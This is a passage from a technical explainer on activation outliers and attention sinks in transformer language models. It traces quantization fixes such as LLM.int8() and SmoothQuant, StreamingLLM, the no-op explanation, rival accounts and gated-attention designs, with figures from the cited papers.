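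The measurements also explained why another 8-bit method had worked better than ordinary scaling. Almost every outlier dimension is entirely positive or entirely negative. Ordinary scaling uses a range centred on zero, so half of it is unused for these dimensions, while the other method shifts the range to fit the data. Shifting the range lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 19.08 to 13.94 when all the numbers in a matrix shared one step size. It no longer helped once the outliers were calculated separately in 16-bit precision.

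LLM.int8() nearly halved the memory needed to run BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, so it could run on a server with eight 24 GB consumer graphics cards. On identical hardware, it slowed BLOOM from 239 to 253 milliseconds per token, because separating the outlier dimensions takes time.

### Dettmers's explanation of the outliers

*LLM.int8()* explains in detail why outliers cause large rounding errors but proposes no cause for the outliers. It cites earlier studies that link them to layer normalisation and to how often tokens occur in the training data, and adds findings on how they vary with model size and perplexity.

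In his post, which he calls "a more speculative version of the paper", Dettmers suggests that a transformer has two streams of processing. One builds up features describing the input, and the other removes irrelevant or noisy features. The outlier dimensions would help the second stream by giving every layer a known place to find a very large number.

His example shows how such a number could switch a feature off. In the activation vector (0, 1, −60, 4), −60 is the outlier. Multiplying the vector by weights of (−1, −1, −1, −1) gives 55, but changing only the outlier's weight to +1 gives −65. Softmax, or any function that turns large negative numbers into zero, then removes the −65 and keeps the 55.

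The arithmetic shows that a network could work this way, but the post has no experiment showing that trained models do. Dettmers acknowledges that many of the extra findings were too hard to verify for the paper and asks readers to "take them with a grain of salt". The drop in the largest attention share after zeroing is consistent with his account, though other explanations could also fit. The repair would work just as well if he were wrong, because it uses only the positions and sizes of the outliers.

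### SmoothQuant: moving the outliers into the weights

A few months later, *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used the same pattern to get the speed that LLM.int8() lacked. It found outliers about 100 times larger than most activations, which left an ordinary dimension with only two or three of the 256 levels that 8 bits provide. It also found that the values in an outlier dimension are large for every token and vary little between tokens.

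This suggests giving each dimension its own step size. In a simulation on Meta's OPT-66B, this gave an average score of 69.4% on four language tests, compared with 69.5% for the 16-bit original and 32.9% when each token had its own step size. But fast 8-bit hardware can't use a different step size for each dimension, because it adds up the contributions of all dimensions before applying any step size.

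SmoothQuant gets round this by rescaling the activations and weights in advance. It divides dimension $j$ of the activations by a factor $s_j$ and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor:

$$XW = \left(X\,\mathrm{diag}(s)^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(s)\,W\right), \qquad s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}$$

The two changes cancel, so in exact arithmetic the model's output is unchanged. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much of the outlier moves into the weights. At $\alpha = 1/2$, the largest activation and the largest weight in each dimension become equal.

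Suppose an outlier dimension reaches 64, an ordinary one reaches 1, and the largest weight for each is 0.25. The factors are then 16 and 2:

| | Largest activation before | Largest weight before | $s_j$ | Largest activation after | Largest weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimension | 64 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary dimension | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the change, the outlier was 64 times as large as the ordinary activation, which had about two steps on each side of zero. Afterwards the outlier is 8 times as large, and the ordinary activation has about 16 steps on each side. The weights, which used to be equal, now differ by a factor of 8. Weights can usually still be rounded well after this change because they are fairly uniform to begin with. For OPT-175B, values of $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked. Lower values left the activations too uneven to round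 well, and higher values made the weights too uneven.

To choose the factors, Xiao and colleagues ran 512 random sentences through each model and recorded the largest value in each dimension. They then built the factors into the weights, usually those of the preceding layer, so the model had no extra work to do when running. The average scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B | GLM-130B |
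|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 71.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 |
| Plain 8-bit | 32.3 | 64.2 | 26.9 |
| LLM.int8() | 71.4 | 68.0 | 73.8 |
| SmoothQuant, new step size for each token | 71.2 | 68.3 | 73.7 |
| SmoothQuant, step sizes fixed in advance | 71.1 | 67.4 | 72.8 |

GLM-130B was evaluated on different tests, so its scores are not comparable with the others. On batches of four 256-token texts, the fixed version of SmoothQuant ran OPT-30B in 228 milliseconds, compared with 343 for the 16-bit model and 388 for LLM.int8(). SmoothQuant also let a 530-billion-parameter model run on 8 processors instead of 16 with the same average score.

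The results for BLOOM weaken the idea that models above 6.7 billion parameters behave alike. BLOOM is about as large as OPT-175B, but plain 8-bit rounding lowered its score by only 4 points, while OPT fell to near chance. Xiao and colleagues also found milder outliers in Meta's LLaMA models than in OPT or BLOOM. Some aspect of a model's design or training evidently matters a great deal, but they did not try to identify it and wrote that they hoped the differences would inspire future research. Their only comment on why outliers exist was to cite Dettmers and colleagues' finding that outliers appear as models grow.

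SmoothQuant resembles QK-Clip, which Moonshot later used on Kimi K2. Both measure a maximum inside the network, use it to rescale weights, and have an exponent that divides the change between two places. Unlike QK-Clip, which changes what an attention head computes, SmoothQuant preserves the model's computation apart from rounding, so it is an unusually clear case of software safely rewriting a finished model's weights without any account of what they do. But it is limited as evidence about self-improvement, because an AI that applied the procedure to its own weights would run faster and use less memory without becoming more capable. In automated AI research, though, those savings would allow more experiments.

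### Why a sliding window fails

The second discovery concerns the memory a model uses while it generates text. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each new token every head uses the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Later text can't change these, so programs store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

The cache grows with every token. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, where every head stores its own keys and values, each token adds $2 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 = 262{,}144$ numbers, or half a megabyte at 16 bits each, so the cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens takes up about 2 GB. Models also tend to fail on texts longer than those they trained on, which were about 4,000 tokens long for Llama-2.

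A sliding window seems to solve both problems. The program keeps the keys and values of, say, the latest 1,024 tokens and discards the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Recent text usually matters most for predicting the next word, so one might expect a small loss of quality. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that the models collapsed as soon as the first token left the cache. (Guangxuan Xiao is the first author of this paper as well as of *SmoothQuant*.)

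They measured the damage by having Llama-2-13B read a book of 65,000 tokens:

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

With the plain window, the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 5,000. Replacing four recent tokens with the book's first four brought this back to about 1 in 5 without enlarging the cache.

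To find out why, Xiao and colleagues averaged the attention logits of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. Heads in the first two layers mostly attended to recent tokens, but in all later layers they attended heavily to the first token. The researchers named such tokens attention sinks.

Losing a sink is so harmful because softmax makes each head's attention shares add up to 100%. Suppose a head gives the first token 90% of its attention and divides the other 10% among the remaining tokens. If the program drops the first token, each remaining share becomes ten times as large, even though those tokens haven't changed. When this happens in most heads of most layers, the model's activations become very different from those it had in training.

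The line breaks were a test of whether the first tokens matter for their meaning or their position. Four line breaks, which carry almost no information, worked nearly as well as the opening of the book, so position accounts for almost all of the effect.

The damage varied widely between models, as a second test on 400,000 tokens of books showed:

| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 kept | 4 kept |
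|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Falcon and Pythia got worse without their first tokens but did not collapse, and keeping one token was enough to restore their performance. Only Llama-2 gained much from keeping four instead of one.

### StreamingLLM

The fix, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the keys and values of the first four tokens and applies the sliding window to the rest, with no retraining. It must also renumber the tokens by their place in the cache. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 when the model is working on token 9, these eight tokens get positions 0 to 7. Otherwise the distance back to the first token would keep growing beyond any distance in the training data.

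With this change, models from the Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia families processed 4 million tokens with stable perplexity. StreamingLLM was up to 22 times faster than the only other method that had preserved quality, which recomputed the whole window for every new token.

Xiao's team also joined the questions from a school science test into one continuous stream. Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91.4% of the easier questions correctly with StreamingLLM, about the same as when it got each question separately. With a plain window, it scored 0.1%.

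The method allows a model to keep running indefinitely but does not give it a longer memory, so these results do not mean that the model can use 4 million tokens of text. It keeps the first four tokens but loses everything else that leaves the window, and would fail to answer a question about an early chapter.

### What Xiao's team said about the cause

StreamingLLM offered a fuller explanation than LLM.int8() or SmoothQuant. Xiao and colleagues argued that softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so "the model tends to dump unnecessary attention values to specific tokens". The first tokens suit this purpose because every later token can attend to them, whereas fewer tokens can attend to one in the middle of the text.

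They also suggested why Llama-2 uses several tokens as attention sinks. Its developers put a start marker at the beginning of each paragraph but cut the text into training samples afterwards, so most samples began with an arbitrary token. Without a consistent first token, the model may have learned to use the first few positions instead.

To test this account, the team trained three models with 160 million parameters each. One was ordinary. Another had an extra token, with a learned representation, at the start of every training sample. The third used a modified softmax with an additional 1 in the denominator:

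$$a_{j}=\frac{e^{z_{j}}}{1+\sum_{m} e^{z_{m}}}$$

Here the shares can add up to less than 1, so a head with nothing to look for does not have to put its attention anywhere. The three models reached these perplexities with a cache of 1,024 tokens:

| Model | No first tokens kept | 1 kept | 4 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.02 |
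| Modified softmax | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.01 |

As predicted, keeping only the learned token was enough. In a separate comparison, adding such a token did not hurt performance on standard benchmarks.

The modified softmax is harder to reconcile with the explanation. If heads use sinks only because their attention shares must add up to 1, a model without that requirement should not need the first tokens, but it failed far more badly without them than the ordinary model did. Xiao and colleagues say that the change eased the problem to some extent but that the model still relied on other initial tokens.

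This may be because the added 1 acts like a token whose logit is always zero. To give it most of the attention, a head would have to push every other logit well below zero, and raising the logit of a real token may be easier to learn. Alternatively, sinks may have some further cause. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and a result from models this small may not hold for larger ones.

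Developers adopted the method anyway. MIT HAN Lab (2025), the group behind StreamingLLM, reports that software from Hugging Face and NVIDIA now includes it, and that OpenAI built attention sinks into its open-weight gpt-oss models. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) lists uses of sinks in long-text generation, faster inference and quantization, but states that "a deep understanding of attention sink in LMs is still lacking".

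Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same order across the field in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Researchers first exploited sinks in 2023, turned to their causes in 2024, and from 2025 concentrated on removing them. The dates are approximate, since *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) explained both outliers and sinks a few months before StreamingLLM appeared. It traced the outliers to attention heads that learn to do nothing.

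## The later explanation that some attention heads learn to do nothing

An attention head sometimes has nothing useful to add to a token. For example, a head that links direct objects to their verbs has nothing to add to a comma. If the head could output zero, the residual connection would carry the comma's vector forward unchanged. But softmax makes the head's shares of attention add up to 1, so it has to attend to something. Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm proposed that heads avoid changing the token's vector much by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call this a no-op, after the processor instruction that does nothing.

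The no-op account connects outliers, which LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant had already dealt with, to sinks, which StreamingLLM would soon deal with as a separate problem. In this account, a sink is a token where a head puts unneeded attention, and an outlier makes that token stand out enough to receive it.

### Why doing nothing takes very large activations

Suppose the logit of the token with the near-zero value exceeds the logits of 1,000 other tokens by a gap $g$. Its share of the attention is

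$$a_s=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+1000}$$

For a share of 99.9%, $e^g$ must equal $999 \times 1{,}000$, so $g = \ln 999{,}000 \approx 13.8$. A share of 99.99% requires a gap of 16.1, and each additional nine adds 2.3. No finite gap brings the other shares to exactly zero.

A gap of 13.8 is small compared with the logits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which reach the thousands. Even the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer, whose QK normalisation keeps logits between −11.3 and 11.3, allows a gap of up to 22.6. The very large activations come from a different part of the network. The token needs a distinctive vector to attract attention from everywhere. One huge entry would make the vector distinctive, but a normalisation layer shrinks that entry before it reaches the head.

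Take a vector of 768 entries, the size used in the language model BERT-base, with one large entry and all the others equal to 1. RMSNorm changes it like this:

| Large entry before | Large entry after | Other entries after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 735 | 27.7 | 0.04 |

The last row uses the average maximum activation that Bondarenko and colleagues measured in BERT. BERT's own normalisation also subtracts the mean, which makes little difference here. Raising the entry from 10 to 100 less than triples its normalised value, which cannot exceed $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to produce a much larger number to widen the logit gap a little.

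The last column shows that once one entry dominates, normalisation shrinks the others to nearly zero, so very different tokens end up with almost the same vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how this happens in current language models. A few early feed-forward blocks strongly amplify any token whose vector points in a certain direction, and the residual stream carries the huge entries through the middle layers. Normalisation then gives all these tokens nearly the same key, whatever the prompt. A head develops a sink if its queries line up better with that key than with ordinary ones.

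Bondarenko and colleagues conclude that outliers tend to grow for as long as training lasts. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a little unwanted attention always goes to other tokens, and the gradient keeps pushing the gap between softmax's inputs slightly wider. The growth should slow down, though, because the gradient shrinks about tenfold each time the unwanted attention does.

### The evidence in BERT and in images

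BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a whole passage at once, and separator tokens mark where each text ends. Bondarenko and colleagues examined the outputs of two of BERT's late feed-forward networks and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and over 97% of them were at separators, full stops and commas.

The team then examined the attention head responsible for the dimension with the most outliers. Nearly all its attention went to separators and punctuation, whose value vectors were small, so the head added almost nothing. On other inputs, some attention also went to ordinary words, and the head updated the representations of only some tokens. A small vision transformer behaved similarly, with patches of plain background in place of punctuation. The value vectors of those patches were smaller than average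 but not as close to zero as those in BERT.

So far the evidence is a correlation between outliers, sinks and small values. If outliers arise because softmax makes it hard for an attention head to do nothing, a network whose heads have an easier way to do nothing should not develop them. The team trained new models to test this prediction.

One of their remedies, clipped softmax, stretches the attention shares slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

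$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(z)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any attention share below 2.9% becomes exactly zero. The BERT models were trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and attention spread evenly over 128 tokens gives each about 0.8%. A head can therefore output nothing by spreading its attention evenly, without needing a sink. Clipping also blocks the gradient, which removes the constant push towards larger outliers.

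The other remedy, gated attention, multiplies the head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(G(x)) \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $G$ is a small function of the token that the network learns with the rest of its weights, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The head skips a token by closing its gate. In BERT the gates add less than 0.009% to the number of weights.

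The team rounded the finished models to 8 bits without any special treatment of outliers, with these results:

| Model | Attention | Before rounding | Largest activation | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (perplexity) | Ordinary | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125M (perplexity) | Ordinary | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
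| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer (accuracy) | Ordinary | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

A control experiment strengthens the BERT result. Clipping only at the top, so that attention shares could reach exactly 1 but not 0, left the largest activation at 741 and the 8-bit perplexity at 1,469. The benefit therefore came from exact zeros, as the no-op explanation implies. A weaker setting of $\gamma = -0.003$ also did little, perhaps because it sets only shares below 0.3% to zero, while evenly spread attention gives each token 0.8%.

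Clipped softmax failed on OPT, and Bondarenko and colleagues say they cannot explain why. It may be because OPT reads from left to right, so its early tokens have few others to attend to and cannot spread their attention thinly enough. Gating worked on all three models, but less completely on larger versions of OPT. At 1.3 billion parameters, it reduced the largest activation from 428 to 67 and the 8-bit perplexity from about 990 to 30, still far worse than the 12.2 before rounding. The no-op explanation probably accounts for most of the outliers in small models, but in larger ones either the explanation or the remedy is incomplete.

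### Which came first, the fixes or the explanation

The idea that some attention heads learn to do nothing is older than the fixes. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured all 144 attention heads of BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator tokens. If attention were even, two separators in a 128-token passage would together get 1/64 of it.

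The researchers considered whether separators might collect information about the whole passage for other heads to read. If so, the separators should attend widely, but they gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. In one head, direct objects attended to their verbs with 87% accuracy, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to a separator. The researchers speculated instead that attending to the separator "might be used as a sort of 'no-op'" when a head's function does not apply.

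As a test, they calculated how much the loss would change if a head attended slightly more or less to a separator. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the effect was very small. The later work helps explain this result. The derivative of a head's output with respect to the attention a token receives is that token's value vector, so a near-zero value vector would produce a very small effect.

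Two months later, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that, in the last layer of BERT models adapted to particular tasks, the separator got the most attention on most tasks, and punctuation did on the rest. A review, *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), mentions the no-op idea. It also cites work that weighted attention by the length of the vectors it multiplies, which made special tokens seem less important, but it concluded that the functions of these tokens were "not yet well understood".

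The first link to outliers also came before LLM.int8(). Su and colleagues credit a 2021 paper on quantization, by the same three Qualcomm researchers who later tested the no-op account, with finding that outliers in the residual stream encourage attention to separators. In order, the record up to StreamingLLM is:

| Date | Work | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Clark and colleagues | Explanation: attention to separators may be a no-op |
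| August 2019 | *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* | Measurement: separators attract the most attention on most tasks |
| February 2020 | *A Primer in BERTology* | Review that repeats the no-op idea |
| November 2021 | The Qualcomm team's earlier paper | Partial explanation: outliers encourage attention to separators |
| August 2022 | LLM.int8() | Fix for outliers |
| November 2022 | SmoothQuant | Fix for outliers |
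| June 2023 | Bondarenko and colleagues | Tested explanation of outliers, with two new fixes |
| September 2023 | StreamingLLM | Fix for the loss of sinks, with an explanation of its own |

The explanation for outliers mostly came after the fixes. A tested account of their cause appeared ten months after LLM.int8(), although the 2019 and 2021 papers together already contained most of it. LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant both worked without using those earlier findings.

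For sinks, the claim is mostly false. The central idea predates StreamingLLM by four years, and the experiments supporting it predate StreamingLLM by three months. A detailed account of why the first token acts as a sink in large language models that process text from left to right did come later, and researchers still disagree about it.

### Rival accounts of what a sink does

The competing accounts are easiest to compare by splitting the output of a head for token $i$ into the part that comes from the sink $s$ and the rest:

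$$o_i = a_{is}\,v_s+\sum_{j\neq s}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

In the no-op account, $v_s$ is close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes. *Massive Activations* (2024) found that this term can instead work as a bias, a constant that the head adds to every token. The contribution from sink tokens was nearly identical for all tokens and across inputs. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model whose heads had an extra learned key and value, both the massive activations and the sink disappeared.

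That experiment is consistent with both accounts, because a head could use the extra key for a no-op by learning a value of zero. A later measurement on Llama-2-7B has a similar weakness. The contributions from the sink had a cosine similarity close to 1 across tokens, but cosine similarity ignores the lengths of vectors, so the contributions could all point the same way and still be too small to matter.

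*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) examined the 124-million-parameter version of the model on 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. Removing only the biases, which are constants that the model adds to its queries, shrank the sink drastically. Similarly, the huge logits in Qwen2.5 come from the biases on its queries and keys. Such biases can't be the general cause of sinks, because many models without them also develop sinks.

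In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue, from theory and experiments, that sinks protect a model against over-mixing. If every head in every layer blended each token with its neighbours, the tokens of a long text could become almost indistinguishable in a deep model. The researchers also show that context length, model depth and the way developers pack texts together for training all affect sinks. Their account is compatible with no-ops, and it offers a reason why a head would so often do best by adding nothing, which Bondarenko and colleagues more or less assumed.

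Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, depart furthest from the no-op account. They argue that a sink marks tokens for later use, which they call "catch, tag, and release". A group of tokens attends to the sink, which adds the same large entry to each of them, and deeper layers use that entry to identify the group.

Their worked example is a two-layer network that averages the numbers after a separator. It represents each number $x$ by the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator by $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. The dot product of a later number $x$ with the separator is $s$, while its dot product with another number $x'$ is only $xx' + 1$, so nearly all of the later number's attention goes to the separator. The first layer reverses the sign of the separator's second entry and adds the result to every number that attends to it. Each of these numbers becomes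 roughly $(x, s)$, while numbers before the separator don't get the large second entry. The second layer attends equally to all the tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries.

In this network the sink's value carries the tag, so setting it to zero would ruin the calculation. The theorem proves that such weights compute the average as $s$ grows. It does not show that a network must learn them, although according to the abstract, simple tasks "necessitate" the mechanism.

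The researchers also looked for the mechanism in Phi-3 Medium, a language model from Microsoft. Tokens that had attended to the same sink in layer 3 still formed a cluster in layer 17. The researchers then compared three methods of removing half of the model's weights. All three did about equally well when the prompt contained no worked examples, but the method that preserved the sinks outperformed the others as the number of examples rose to five. This fits the idea that tags help a model to keep examples apart, but the three methods differ in more than their effect on sinks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the older explanations, no-ops and biases, correctly describe the sink at the first token, and that tagging describes the sinks that appear later in a text.

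### One attention pattern, two computations

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether different kinds of sink coexist. They distinguish a no-op from a broadcast, in which the sink has a value of ordinary size and sends the same update to many tokens. Both produce the same bright stripe on an attention map.

They prove that a strong sink can be a no-op only if its value is small. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest share of attention that any of the tokens concerned gives to anything else, $\delta$ the greatest length their output may have, and $V_{\max}$ the length of the longest value vector. Attention outside the sink can contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so the contribution from the sink, which is at least $(1-\epsilon)$ times its value, cannot exceed $\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}$. Therefore

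$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink takes 99.9% of the attention and the output is at most 1% of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value is at most about 1.1% of $V_{\max}$. If it takes only 70%, the limit is 44%, which rules out very little. The head may still output nothing, because the other tokens' values can cancel the sink's. The researchers trained a small head that had to output zero for some tokens and copy the rest. It consistently learned to use a sink with a near-zero value and did not rely on cancellation.

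The query and key weights of that small head also developed a spectral spike, meaning their product stretched vectors far more in one direction than in any other. Spectral spikes and massive activations can both steer attention towards a sink. But Fesser and colleagues point out that neither is enough to show that a head performs a no-op, because neither depends on the value the head receives. NVIDIA's team, for example, got warning of growing logits from the singular values it tracked, but could not have used them to distinguish a head that was doing nothing from one that was sending information to every token.

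The researchers found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a large vision model. In early and middle layers, the sinks' values were less than a fifth of the usual length, which suggests no-ops. In deeper layers, many sinks had values of normal length and gave every patch nearly the same update. Some heads had a sink for almost 80% of images, while neighboring heads never had one.

To check these labels, the team altered the sinks and measured how the model's final description of each patch changed. Setting the value of a suspected no-op sink to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary value or blocking attention to it disrupted the model. Removing the contribution of a suspected broadcast sink changed the output. These results are what one would expect if both labels are right, at least for vision models. Nobody has yet shown that sinks in language models divide into the same two kinds,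 though Zhang and colleagues describe something close to a broadcast.

In their survey, Su and colleagues also treat most of the accounts as complementary. They think the limits of softmax explain why sinks arise, outliers provide the numerical mechanism, and the bias account describes what the sinks do. They cite interventions that support the link with softmax. In one study, adding 1 to softmax's denominator cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Replacing softmax with a function whose outputs need not add up to 1 removed sinks from models with 340 million parameters. Another intervention supports the link with outliers. In a Qwen3 model with 6,144 small feed-forward networks, removing three that produced extreme activations made the sinks collapse, and the model began to write repetitive, uninformative text.

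The result for the added 1 is hard to reconcile with the StreamingLLM experiment, in which a model trained with the same change still failed badly without its first tokens. But the two studies measured different things, and a model might give the first token little attention and still depend on it. Su and colleagues list two larger gaps in the no-op account. Nobody has worked out how attention to the sink and the shrinking of the sink's value reinforce each other during training, or what makes the value shrink.

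### Designs that give heads a way to do nothing

Gated attention had its largest published test in 2025. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared about 30 variants at Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. Most of the comparisons used a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. In the best design each token's own vector controls a gate on every entry of every head's output. These are the main results, where MMLU is a broad test of knowledge:

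| Version | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Gate on every entry of the output | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate on the values instead | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 5.917 | 59.02 | 36.4% | 471 |
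| Gate that cannot close below 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% | 892 |

Extra weights do not explain the improvement. One gate per head adds only 1.6 million parameters, while adding 400 million parameters of extra experts lowered the perplexity only to 5.964. Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary version diverged at a high learning rate, while the gated version trained normally and reached a lower perplexity than either version had at a lower rate.

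The last row of the table helps separate two possible reasons for the gain: the gate lets heads do nothing, or it lets them compute more. A gate that never closes below 0.5 cannot silence a head, and the sink stayed almost as strong as before, yet this gate produced nearly half of the improvement in perplexity. Normalising each head's output without a gate produced about two thirds of it. This counts against no-ops as the explanation, because normalisation scales a tiny output back up and so makes it harder for a head to do nothing. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part of the gain to non-linearity. Without a gate, a head multiplies by two matrices in a row, which can do no more than one matrix could. Almost any non-linear step between them lets the head compute more.

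The same table weakens the link between attention sinks and massive activations in the original no-op account. Gating the values reduced the largest activations nearly as much as the best design did, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sinks do not require massive activations. The average maximum with value gating was still large, at 125, so it may be safer to conclude that sinks do not require activations in the thousands.

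Removing sinks helped most clearly on long texts. The team first trained its models further to handle 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated and ordinary versions scored about the same on a long-context test, 79.8 and 79.5. They then extended both to 128,000 tokens without more training, by rescaling how the models represent positions. After this change, the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens fell to 37.9 and the gated model's to 72.9. At 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The researchers suggest that sinks cannot adapt to the changed positions while gates can, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

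The no-op explanation probably doesn't deserve credit for all of this. The Alibaba team cites the Qualcomm paper as the work closest to its own, but says it started from the fact that gates had worked well in many earlier networks, some from the 1990s, and that nobody had isolated their effect. It tried gates in five positions, compared the results by perplexity and benchmark scores, and then tried to explain them. The no-op explanation helped the team interpret its best design and may have helped suggest it, but black-box tuning could have found that design too.

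OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a feature that follows the no-op idea more directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned term in the denominator of every head's softmax, which amounts to

$$a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_m e^{z_m}}$$

If training raises $b$ well above the other logits, the head puts almost no attention on any token. OpenAI likens the term to attention sinks and to an earlier proposal to add 1 to the denominator, which is equivalent to setting $b = 0$. The model card's description of the architecture doesn't compare the model with a version that lacks the term, so the term's benefit is unknown.

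*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has sinks at the first token, particularly in its middle layers, although this term should have made them unnecessary if they existed only to let heads do nothing. The awkwardness of a fixed added 1 is unlikely to be the reason, because gpt-oss can learn a larger $b$. The paper's hypothesis is that the model still uses the first token to add a constant, because the extra term has no value vector and so only lets a head add nothing. The remaining sinks are some of the better evidence for the bias account, though nobody has tested the hypothesis by training the same model with a learned value vector for the extra term.

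Attention residuals, a newer design, add a second softmax. They replace the fixed sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of the outputs of earlier layers, and the softmax sets the weights. These weights must also add up to 1, so a layer with nothing to contribute has the same problem as a head with nothing to contribute.

In *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) converted a Llama model with about a billion parameters to this design and continued its training. Attention became more concentrated on the start of the text. The activations also became more extreme. Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the rarest values are and is 3 for a bell curve, rose from about 3 to over 100 in the first layer and 50 to 70 in later ones. The largest activation rose from under 5 to 28. Other researchers have found massive activations throughout the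 Llama family, so the starting figures are surprisingly low, and the size of the increase may depend on where the team measured.

Their formal argument that the second softmax makes the problem worse is weak. They add up three measures of bad routing and conclude that the total is at least as high as in an ordinary transformer, but they assume from the start that each measure is at least as high. The experiments are stronger evidence. The team added 1 to the denominator of both softmaxes and gave less weight to layers whose heads were mostly doing nothing. Compared with unmodified attention residuals, this cut both the largest activation and the perplexity after rounding to 8 bits by an average of 82% across three models. All three started as trained ordinary transformers, so the experiments don't show whether a network trained with attention residuals from the beginning would develop the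 same outliers.

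## Monitors designed from a theory or a known fault

Researchers mostly noticed outliers and attention sinks as strange numbers first and tested explanations for them later. Sometimes engineers instead start with a theory of training or knowledge of a particular fault, use it to predict what a number inside the network should be, and then measure that number. The measurement is easier to interpret because they can compare it with the prediction. The best-developed example concerns how the size of activations changes as networks get wider.

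### Why wider networks need different settings

A network's width is the number of entries in its vectors. Searching for the best learning rate on a very large model costs too much, so engineers would like to find it on a narrow model and copy it to a wide one, but this usually fails. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper led by researchers at Microsoft, trained small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate changed by roughly a factor of ten across these widths, and when the widest network used the narrowest one's best rate, it performed very badly or diverged.

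The reason is that each entry of a layer's output is a sum of $n$ terms, where $n$ is the width:

$$y_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,x_j$$

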